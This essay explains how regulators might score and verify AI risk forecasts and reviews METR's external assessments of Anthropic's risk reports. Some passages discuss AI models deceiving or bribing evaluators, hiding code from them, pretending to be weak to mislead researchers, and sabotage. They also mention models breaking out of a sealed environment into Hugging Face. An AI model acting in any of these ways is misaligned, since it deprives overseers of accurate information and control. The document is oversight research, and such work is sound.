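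Both developers could also call everything harmless. Each would then score 0.02 every time, compared with an average of 0.15 if both were honest. That would be a serious flaw in an AI regulator's scheme, since "harmless" is usually what developers want the regulator to believe. The regulator also has to know the 40 and 15 percent figures in advance, and it probably won't know them for new technology.

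Drazen Prelec's Bayesian Truth Serum, published in 2004, does not require those figures. Each person gives an answer and also predicts what share of the others will give each possible answer. A person who gives answer *k* scores

ln(*x*ₖ ÷ *y*ₖ) + *α* × Σⱼ *x*ⱼ ln(*p*ⱼ ÷ *x*ⱼ).

Here *x* is the share of people who give an answer, *y* is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, and *p* is this person's own prediction. The sum covers every possible answer *j*, and *α* is a positive weight that the organizer chooses. Higher scores are better. The term before the plus sign, called the information score, rewards an answer that is more common than people predicted. The rest rewards accurate predictions and reaches its maximum of zero when *p* equals *x*.

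The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence about everyone else's. Suppose a regulator asks a large number of experts whether AI will give novices meaningful help in making a biological weapon by 2028. The evidence the experts have seen is equally likely to be alarming or reassuring. If it is alarming, 60 percent of them privately believe the answer is yes, and if it is reassuring, 20 percent do. An expert who believes the answer is yes infers a 75 percent chance that the evidence is alarming and predicts that 50 percent will answer yes. An expert who believes the answer is no infers a one in three chance and predicts 33 percent. If everyone else is honest, the information scores are as follows.

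| Answer given | Score if evidence is alarming | Score if evidence is reassuring | Average expected by an expert who believes yes | Average expected by an expert who believes no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.34 | −0.59 | **0.11** | −0.28 |
| No | −0.34 | 0.24 | −0.19 | **0.05** |

Both kinds of expert expect to do better by answering honestly. The rest of the formula doesn't change this, because in a large group one person's answer has almost no effect on it.

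### Pricing AI risk with a survey

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes using this method to set fees. Developers would have to join a government scheme that covers disasters too large for private insurers, and pay a fee for each large training run. A government agency would estimate how much harm each kind of disaster would do. The probabilities would come from a regular survey of experts, including the developers themselves. Bayesian Truth Serum would determine how much each respondent earns. A developer that had skipped the latest survey could not train a new frontier model until the next survey.

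Trout wants the fee to give developers a reason to reduce risk. Under the American scheme for nuclear accidents, the government charged each plant according to its maximum power output, so taking more care did not lower an operator's fee. Trout also argues that a survey protects secrets, because a developer can reveal what its private information implies about risk without revealing the information itself.

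Developers still have a conflict of interest. In the table, an expert who believes yes loses about 0.3 points by answering no. If a false "no" would save a developer $50 million in fees, the regulator would have to pay about $165 million per point to make honesty worthwhile. Trout recognizes this problem and suggests either making the payments much larger or ignoring a developer's own answer when setting its fee. Under the second option, a developer's answer would affect only its competitors' fees. Trout expects this to stop developers from jointly giving low forecasts, since each would gain by raising its rivals' fees, but the same incentive could make them exaggerate.

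The proposal has other defences. Most respondents would be independent experts, so everyone could expect the majority to be honest. The government would fine collusion heavily and reward whistleblowers. It would also forbid participants from polling the experts just before the official survey, because someone who knows how others will answer can exploit the scoring. Trout acknowledges the method needs more testing.

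Bayesian Truth Serum also seems poorly suited to the information a regulator most wants, which is what only one company knows. Suppose a developer has an unreleased model that can already give novices dangerous help, and nobody outside knows about it. If experts are asked whether such a model exists, the developer knows that few will answer "yes" and that few expect others to. An honest "yes" and a false "no" would each be about as common as predicted, so either would score about zero. The developer would therefore have almost no reason to reveal its secret, although the method can still draw out opinions that many experts hold privately.

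### Few developers, with a common interest

These methods work best with many participants who have nothing to gain from the answer. Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, and most of them gain if the regulator thinks the risks are low. With five developers, three that lower their forecasts can set the median. They could do this without a secret agreement, because companies publish safety reports and each can see what its rivals admit to, so each may learn to avoid giving the highest number.

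Rivalry between developers may help, because a developer that believes a competitor is understating the danger has a reason to report it. A regulator could try to strengthen that rivalry with a prize for the most accurate forecaster. However, *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, by Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, shows that forecasters can often improve their chance of winning such a prize by reporting more extreme probabilities than they believe, even if the contest uses a proper scoring rule.

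Suppose one developer gives an event an 80 percent chance, and its only rival believes the chance is 70 percent. If the rival reports 70, it wins only if the event doesn't happen, which it thinks is 30 percent likely. If it reports 81, it wins if the event happens, so by its own estimate the false report raises its chance of the prize from 30 to 70 percent.

Witkowski and colleagues solve this with a lottery in which a better score gives a developer a better chance of winning. With two developers, each starts with a 50 percent chance and gains or loses half the difference between their Brier scores. The developer that believes 70 percent would then have a 50.5 percent chance of winning if it reported honestly, and 49.9 percent if it reported 81 percent. Honest reporting is again the better strategy, but the advantage is so small that even a small stake in the regulator's decision would outweigh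 it.

### The EU's pooled forecasts

The EU has considered a forecasting exercise for the companies that signed its code of practice. In the version under discussion on March 27, 2026, signatories would answer the same risk questions once or twice a year, and their answers would go into an anonymous pool. The exercise could supply the pooled forecasts that the code already lets signatories use when they estimate their own timelines.

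The AI Office does not appear to have announced since then whether it will go ahead. It met signatories on July 17, but CADE Project's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) mentions only monitoring models after release, competitors' unsafe models and web crawlers, not forecasts. The office sent developers its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November it gave the AI Act's Advisory Forum a review of AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). Pooled forecasts from signatories would have fitted well into that review.

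Anonymity should make developers more candid. A company could report a 40 percent chance of a dangerous capability without frightening investors, inviting a lawsuit or drawing stricter treatment than its rivals. An anonymous report also can't trigger a delay for the company that filed it, so the company has no reason to report just under a threshold.

Pooling forecasts can also improve accuracy. Suppose five developers give an event chances of 5, 10, 10, 15 and 60 percent. Their average forecast is 20 percent, which gets a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.64 if the event happens and 0.04 if it doesn't. The developers' own scores average 0.68 and 0.08. Whenever forecasts differ, the average forecast scores better than the forecasters' average score, and the gap equals the variance of the forecasts, here 0.04.

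But the most useful answer in that pool is the 60, because the developer that gave it may be the only company to have trained a model with the capability in question. If the AI Office received only the average, it would not know that anyone was alarmed. If it received a list of unnamed answers, it could see the outlier but would not know whom to ask about it. It also could not tell whether the same company's errors favored that company every year. A developer could submit a careless or dishonest answer at no risk to itself.

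With so few signatories, the answers might not stay anonymous. Each company could exclude its own answer and guess who gave the others, and a company that had just announced a breakthrough would be easy to identify.

The AI Office could keep some of both advantages by having an independent body give each company a permanent code number. Officials would see each numbered company's answers and its record over several years, and they could send written questions to an outlier through the same body. The body would reveal a name only if a company's forecasts were repeatedly wrong in one direction or its answer suggested immediate danger. That rule would make companies somewhat less candid, so the office would have to publish it before collecting the first answers.

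### The dispute over perplexity

Forecasts are easier to compare when every company measures progress in the same way. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, and use this measure in shared safety standards.

Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of a text. Its loss is the average logarithmic score of those predictions, where lower is better, and perplexity is the same measure on a different scale. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI put the loss at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these figures use natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model gave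 to the actual next piece of text rose from 37 percent for GPT-3.5 to 47 percent for the model that produced the mathematics.

OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities when the loss falls to between 0.68 and 0.70. It also said that another rapid series of advances in this stage of training could conceivably come as soon as 2027. A regulator could check when a model's loss reaches 0.70, but would have more trouble deciding whether the resulting capabilities were "transformative". The 2027 forecast can't be proved wrong, because OpenAI said only that the advances "could conceivably" come that soon.

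OpenAI wants to use the measure to slow development at agreed points. Developers would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not pass each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the company's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called on November 30 for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability.

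Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve, called loss an excellent research tool and said he was eager to work on shared measures. But he thought loss had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss depends only on the first stage of training. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks such as writing code and solving science problems, and it can become much more capable without any fall in loss.

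oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, gives the figures that Kaplan used for OpenAI's models.

| Model | Loss (lower is better) | Score on a capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the best loss of the four but scores well below o3 on the index. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. A regulator that watched only loss would have missed this progress.

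oaoage also reports Kaplan's argument that a developer can change its loss figure by altering how it trains the model or formats the test. In addition, a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. Developers already measure loss with their own code, so their figures are not directly comparable, and an outsider can compare only how fast each company's curve is falling.

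An independent laboratory could make developers' figures comparable by testing every model on the same secret text. It would have to measure loss per character or byte, because models divide text into pieces of different sizes. This would not solve the reinforcement learning problem, which comes from what loss measures. Kaplan proposes to address that problem by combining several measures, including overall capability, a model's ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had already suggested publishing how much research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents and how a company divides its computing power.

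Both companies have an interest in the choice of measure. A developer ahead in reinforcement learning would prefer a limit on loss, while one ahead in predicting text would prefer a limit on something else. Publishing loss figures also had a drawback for OpenAI because, as Pachocki acknowledged, they show competitors where it stands. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, called perplexity a good candidate for one of several measures. He quoted someone at METR who doubted that perplexity was exactly right for setting the pace but thought it much better than computing power, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently.

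Perplexity may be more useful for testing forecasters than for setting limits. Before training begins, a regulator could ask each developer to predict its next model's perplexity, and an outside laboratory could measure it months later. A developer that couldn't predict it accurately would deserve little trust on harder questions.

### Expert panels

Comparing developers' forecasts with one another can't reveal a bias they all share, so a regulator also needs forecasts from people who don't work for the developers. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate forecasting). The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers a survey from May and June.

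The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do at least $100 billion in damage. Superforecasters said 70 percent and the public 35 percent. Experts and superforecasters both gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2031. Multiplying the experts' two figures gives a roughly 15 percent chance of such an event by 2031. California's definition of a catastrophic risk also starts at just over 50 deaths or serious injuries, so if a developer's confidential summary was much more reassuring, officials there could ask the developer to explain the difference.

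The panel also gave a 50 percent chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign access to two Anthropic models. The institute ruled that the suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models. A developer judging its own forecast could easily have ruled the other way.

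Experts on AI do not necessarily forecast it better than other people. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 specialists and superforecasters. By mid-2025, 38 of the near-term questions had resolved, and the two groups had been about equally accurate overall, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. A regulator choosing a panel might therefore consider candidates' past accuracy before their job titles.

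Outside panels know less than developers about unreleased models, but a regulator can ask developers to forecast capabilities and panels to forecast the risk if models reach them. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters about human-caused epidemics. The median specialist estimated a 0.3 percent annual risk of an epidemic that killed 100,000 people. The estimate rose to 1.5 percent if AI models reached several stated capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test.

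A developer could forecast the chance that its next model will have those capabilities, and outsiders could estimate the harm that would follow. If the developer said 60 percent, the combined estimate would be 0.6 × 1.5 percent + 0.4 × 0.3 percent, or about 1 percent a year. The developer would have no influence over the estimate of harm, which no test can settle. It might still understate the chance that its model will have the capabilities, but the regulator could later score that forecast against the results of an outside test.

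### Forecasts made by AI models

People tire of answering hundreds of questions, and a panel's estimates may be out of date within months. In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a website where AI models make the forecasts. The models run every week, search the web, and give short reasons and sources with their probabilities (Forecasting Research Institute, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, 2026). AIRO publishes the median forecast of four leading models.

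The table compares their first forecasts with the experts' answers to a similar question, about the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity.

| By the end of | Median expert | Median of the AI models |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.3% | 0.47% |
| 2050 | 2% | 6% |
| 2100 | 5% | 12.3% |

Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) compares these forecasts with Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance of human extinction within a few decades. Amodei has inside information that the panel lacks, but he was answering a different question, so a regulator can't tell how much of the gap between the forecasts comes from that information.

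AIRO also forecasts how risk depends on AI progress. Each model predicts how the best AI system will score on a capability index six months later, then estimates the risk if progress is faster than predicted. When the models assumed a score at the 75th percentile of their forecasts, their estimated risk of catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. A regulator could use a calculation like this to decide in advance how to respond to a surprising test result.

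The four models at launch were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, so the companies whose risks AIRO tracks also trained its forecasters. There is no sign that either company has slanted its models' answers, but a regulator that relied on such forecasts would give both companies a reason to do so. The models may also make similar mistakes because they learned from similar text. Their forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5 percent for Opus 5 to 7.5 percent for GPT-6 Astra, a wide spread for forecasters with access to the same public information.

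How well AI models forecast is disputed. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test that uses questions from public data series and prediction markets. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The institute had last collected superforecasters' answers in 2024 and had to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to comparing improving AI systems with people's answers from two years earlier. Good Judgment has a stake in the dispute because it sells superforecasters' services, but the institute also listed this weakness and planned to collect new human forecasts in the autumn.

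ForecastBench shows forecasters the current market price on market questions. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, checked 527 forecasters on the leaderboard in August and found none that reliably beat that price. A system that mostly repeats the price can score well without much judgement. No market price exists for most of what a regulator wants to know about an unreleased model, so a good score on market questions is weaker evidence than it looks that a system can forecast what the regulator needs.

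### Evaluators inside the companies

AIRO's models can read only public information. Abaluck's June 2026 proposal would give AI forecasters access to the companies' own records. A government agency, or a contractor working for it, would build several forecasting systems, called evaluators, on top of leading AI models. The evaluators would have read-only access to every frontier developer's code, training runs and research notes, and would estimate the chance of particular disasters over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months if a company continued with its plans.

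A high enough forecast would trigger oversight, most naturally a pause in development while people audited the company. Work could resume once the forecast risk of resuming had fallen for a fixed period. Unlike rules triggered by a model demonstrating a dangerous ability, this one could take effect beforehand. The forecast would also no longer come from the party with money at stake, which is one of the solutions Lovén and colleagues recommend for forecasts that trigger regulation.

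To show that AI forecasters are good enough to consider, Abaluck compared the best models of July 2024 with those of 2025 and 2026 on ForecastBench. The two groups had answered different questions, so he linked them through two older models whose Brier scores had differed by a steady 0.015 over the six rounds in which both competed. He also chose the best recent model for each round using only earlier results, so that a model would get no credit for a lucky round. The newer models did better, by an amount that would arise by chance only about 13 times in 1,000. Abaluck judged them comparable to the median member of the public but still worse than superforecasters. The institute's July results came a month later and suggest that the gap with superforecasters has largely closed.

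That evidence concerns public questions. Abaluck says that models with inside information would still have to pass the tests described earlier and beat superforecasters and prediction markets, first on ordinary events and then on warning signs of catastrophe. He wants human superforecasters to supplement the models until the models match them. He also suggests that developers run internal prediction markets and give employees money that they must use to trade.

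The proposal does not settle what forecast should trigger a pause. Abaluck says a more than 10 percent chance of human extinction within a year would require immediate action, but that much smaller risks might also justify a shutdown. AIRO's models estimate a 0.01 percent chance of a lesser catastrophe within 12 months. Within that range, the choice of threshold would matter far more than any plausible improvement in the evaluators' accuracy.

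The most obvious practical objection is that developers' secrets could leak. An evaluator built on Anthropic's Claude would be reading OpenAI's code, and Anthropic might learn from it. Abaluck would run evaluators in secure environments with no outward network connection, releasing only the probabilities and sealed explanations for the regulator. But OpenAI also thought it had sealed off the models that broke into Hugging Face, and a system that could read every leading developer's code would be a far more valuable target. Sealed explanations also make mistakes harder to find. A company that had to stop work because of a probability would want to challenge the reasoning in court, and outside experts couldn't help check it.

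Developers could also hide information. Abaluck proposes regular audits to check that evaluators receive complete records, and penalties that rise from large fines to loss of permission to train models and to criminal charges. Those penalties could deter a company from deleting files, but they would be less effective against decisions that managers made aloud and never recorded, or research notes that staff worded carefully because they knew evaluators would read them.

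AI models might deceive the evaluators too. Abaluck considers whether a developer's models might offer an evaluator something in return for a misleading forecast. He would use several evaluators of different origins, keep their identities from the developers, and respond harshly to any sign of communication. He doubts that anyone can entirely prevent models from hiding code from an evaluator. He wants evaluators to allow for this in their forecasts, which would require them to estimate how much they had not seen.

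## What outside reviewers found in developers' risk reports

Human reviewers already do some of what Abaluck wants AI evaluators to do. Since 2025 Anthropic has let staff of the nonprofit METR read unpublished versions of its risk reports, study internal data and question employees. In an external review like this, outsiders assess a developer's report with access to some of the developer's non-public evidence. METR has published several such reviews, which give regulators some idea of how much reviewers can establish with this kind of access.

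### What a reviewer can check

Suppose a developer forecasts that its next model won't be able to run an AI research project alone. The developer says that only 2 of the 50 researchers it surveyed think the current model comes close, that the current model fails most of the company's research tests, and that the company's models have been improving at a steady pace.

A reviewer can count the survey answers again and ask whether researchers' opinions are a good guide to what a model can do. With access to the model, the reviewer can also rerun the tests. But no record or test can establish that the pace of progress will stay steady. The reviewer can only judge whether the forecast follows from the evidence and which assumptions it depends on, and another competent reviewer might disagree.

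External review can catch mistakes and omissions months before a forecast resolves, which scoring can't. The regulator still has to score the forecast once it resolves.

### The 2025 pilot

Anthropic's 2025 pilot report covered sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. The company argued that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 was very low. It relied on three general claims: that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks lasting more than tens of minutes, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on such tasks, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

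According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave the reviewers the full report, a draft critique by its own stress-testing team, samples of data from its tests of the model's behaviour, and the evidence it had used to decide that Opus 4 was below an autonomy threshold.

METR also asked Anthropic to confirm an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that METR expected its verdict to depend on. It followed up on some of the answers, asking, for example, about a deceptive persona that Anthropic had noticed in early versions of the model, and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the documents behind it. Anthropic replied partly in writing and partly on calls. METR published the questions but could not publish the answers.

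A regulator could copy the checklist with little effort. A developer can leave an awkward fact out of a long report without writing anything false, but that is much harder when someone asks about the fact directly.

An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The published version lists 3 significant and 9 minor ones, partly because Anthropic revised its report in response. Some of the remaining disagreements were about what the evidence meant. Anthropic had cited how easily outsiders could trick Opus 4 as a sign of its limited abilities. METR thought this was barely evidence, since a capable model can be gullible. Anthropic had also argued that a model would gain little by pretending to be weak. METR replied that a model that did so could mislead researchers about longer-term trends while it waited for a better opportunity.

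METR's main objection was that Opus 4 could in theory be doing a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests would not reveal. METR thought this unlikely, given experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities, and agreed that the risk was low.

The pilot also included something like a forecast. Anthropic said its conclusion would hold for future models within a stated scope, so a reviewer could later check whether a new model fell within it. METR agreed that Opus 4.1 fell within the scope, relying partly on details of how the two models differed that Anthropic kept out of the public version. This is a sensible way to write a forecast that reviewers can use, but it doesn't predict when a model will fall outside the scope, which a regulator planning ahead would most like to know.

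### A survey of 16 staff

In early 2026 METR reviewed a second sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, while Anthropic was still revising it. METR (2026) published separate reviews of the February 11 and March 3 versions and expected Anthropic to update the public text to match the later one.

METR was more critical of another Anthropic document from that February, the company-wide Risk Report. In it, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Its finding about Opus 4.6's capability rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic staff. METR criticized the survey's small sample and coarse questions, and found that when one person left a question unanswered, Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a negative.

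The miscount made little statistical difference. If all 16 people had said that the model could not do a researcher's job, their answers would show, at the usual 5 percent significance level, only that no more than about 17 percent of all staff thought it could. With 15 answers, the figure is about 18 percent. But nobody outside the company could have found the error without seeing the answers, and a regulator that receives only summaries, as California does, would have to trust the count.

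METR raised a more serious objection to the argument itself, saying that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up AI research substantially before automating it fully. If AI instantly did 80 percent of the work on every project and people did the remaining 20 percent at their usual speed, projects would finish five times as fast, but every employee could still truthfully say that the model could not replace a researcher.

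Better questions would help, but people find it hard to judge how much AI helps them. In METR's survey of AI use, published in May, the median answer for the change in the value of respondents' work was 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question, and the median for the change in speed was 3 times. METR (2026) expected the speed figure to be higher than the value figure and gave tentative reasons to doubt the size of the answers. Answering identically worded questions, respondents estimated a change in value of 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. METR could check that forecast by asking the question again next spring.

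METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion in Anthropic's original report if it had relied only on the evidence given there. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of any public report that the model had automated an important field. Anthropic planned changes to its text, but METR still thought, in the updated version of its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion.

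METR thought Anthropic had reached the right answer, but by a method that couldn't be relied on to do so next time. A regulator that asked reviewers only to approve or reject a report would not have learned this. METR recommended that Anthropic report more leading indicators, which are measurements that would reveal an acceleration early. Anthropic later admitted that it had noticed a significant acceleration only after the fact, which suggests that this was good advice.

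### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The next dispute was about Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, which METR calls an early warning threshold. A model crosses it if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Crossing it can make a full external review mandatory.

In its public Risk Report for August 2026, Anthropic called the speed-up from AI significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It also wrote that Claude produced a "large majority" of the code merged into its production systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he was impressed by how much the company revealed, provided it was not silently leaving out the worst.

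METR could test that condition for one section because it had the private version. In that version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. Brinsa reported that METR used the private figures to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

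METR was right about this. If the uncertainty around 1.97 had a standard deviation of 0.3, the chance that the true figure was above 2 would be about 46 percent. Anthropic's belief that its estimate was on the high side would lower that somewhat, but "not yet" is still an odd way to describe a probability close to 50 percent.

Anthropic's figure was just under a threshold, where forecasts can be expected to cluster. METR had enough access to rule out that Anthropic had privately settled on a much higher number and published a lower one, but METR could not see why the company chose the more reassuring wording.

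METR could judge that the mid-July models had plausibly crossed the threshold and still agree that they posed little catastrophic risk, because the threshold measures the pace of progress. Fast progress may lead to dangerous models later, even if no existing model is dangerous.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published that review on November 5 with its own assessment of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. From August 12 to October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic also shared scores for unreleased models and forecasts of a future model's results.

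METR could not search Anthropic's systems freely, and the company could decline individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models itself, so it relied on the scores Anthropic gave it. There is no sign that those scores were wrong, but a government inspector would still want to rerun a few of the tests.

The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score had risen since October 2025 with how fast it had risen before then.

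| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, using all it saw | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |

The main estimate means Anthropic's models made about two years of progress, at the old pace, in one year. The 95 percent interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out the uncertainty from METR's choice of which models to include and from its assumption about how the difficulty of test questions is distributed. The assumption about difficulty can matter a great deal. Suppose one model solves 50 of 100 tasks, the next solves 80 and a third solves 95. The third model is a small improvement on the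 second if the last 20 tasks are only slightly harder than the rest, but a large one if they are far harder, so the same scores can imply different amounts of acceleration. METR thought most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The result also depends on the period chosen for comparison. If Anthropic's normal pace was 10 points a year but it gained only 8 a year in the earlier period, a gain of 16 points in the past year would look like a doubling when it was really 1.6 times the normal pace. METR noted that a relatively slow stretch before late 2025 could have had this effect. Anthropic's policy instead uses the fastest sustained rate as its baseline.

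Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) that adding unreleased models raised an earlier estimate of about 1.7, from the published documentation for a Claude Haiku model, to about 1.9. Adding them also made a lasting change of pace look more plausible than a single jump. An outsider who watched only product launches would have had a weaker case for acceleration and would have made it later.

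### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

The acceleration was harder to explain than to measure. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October, and thought other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor, but the staff as a whole did not agree on an answer.

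Judging by these figures, Anthropic could say that AI had not doubled its speed and still be over its threshold. If progress is running at twice the old rate and AI supplies 80 percent of the increase, progress without AI would run at 1.2 times the old rate. AI would then be multiplying the company's speed by 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7. This would still meet the threshold, which requires that overall progress has doubled and that AI is plausibly a substantial cause. A regulator should insist that a developer say whether it is comparing its current rate of progress with the old rate or with the rate it would have without AI.

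In informal polls on Anthropic's chat system in October, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the figure need not contradict a doubling of overall progress. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

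Cotra starts from the fact that better algorithms are only one source of progress. In the earlier example of Anthropic's threshold, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined factor of 9. Doubling the pace means reaching a factor of 81 in a year. If computing power still only triples, algorithms have to improve by a factor of 27, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so tripling the pace takes nine times as much labour. Under a range of assumptions, Cotra got a factor of 4 to 9. New ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra's rough final guess was 10.

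That is surprisingly close to 12, but the agreement depends on the simple model, and an average of emoji votes is weak evidence for it. The calculation is more useful as a warning about staff surveys, because Anthropic's employees could report a huge improvement in their own productivity before the company's overall progress had doubled.

Cotra thought the threshold had already been crossed. Cotra wrote that a simple extrapolation from a speed-up that feeds on itself implies superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within a year. METR's assessment contained no forecast for future models. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. But it also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without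 people. Someone could accept every measurement in the assessment and still reject Cotra's extrapolation, because it depends on an assumption about how the process will continue.

Outsiders who study the question for a living had not expected even the present speed. Mowshowitz points out that METR's team did not expect substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Inside access seems to have mattered more than expertise here, and a regulator that relied on outside experts alone would have been far behind.

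### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the missing material. In the 2025 pilot the redactions were small, and METR judged that they reasonably balanced the company's commercial interests against the public's interest in transparency. In November, Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

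The missing material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic's reason for the cuts was that the information could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees its Responsible Scaling Policy, acknowledged that the cuts made METR's work harder to check, and said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Brinsa noted that METR recorded the company's reason without endorsing it. METR said the public had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

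The reason is plausible. If a company has found a way to double its pace, describing the method would help competitors, and spreading it might make everyone less safe. But the evidence that could most help a rival is also likely to best explain the acceleration, so this rule will tend to remove the evidence a reader needs.

METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain about it. Because of this ambiguity, readers have to trust METR's interpretation as well as its honesty in reporting the evidence, and not everyone on METR's team agreed on the main conclusion.

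Partway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving capabilities and safety work. METR had not yet reached any conclusion about the split, so the decision does not suggest that Anthropic was hiding a bad result. Still, Anthropic has proposed that developers publish this split, and an outside check would have made its own figures more believable.

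Competition is a much weaker reason to withhold evidence from a regulator than from the public, because a regulator can keep it confidential, as the European AI Office already does with the reports it receives. Mowshowitz wanted Congress to see the full assessment and supported the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Officials who read the redacted evidence could at least say whether they agreed with METR's interpretation.

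### Whether companies act on outside findings

Developers may not fix the problems that outside reviewers find. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, looked for public evidence of how companies responded to such findings. It covered 449 evaluation reports published by government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

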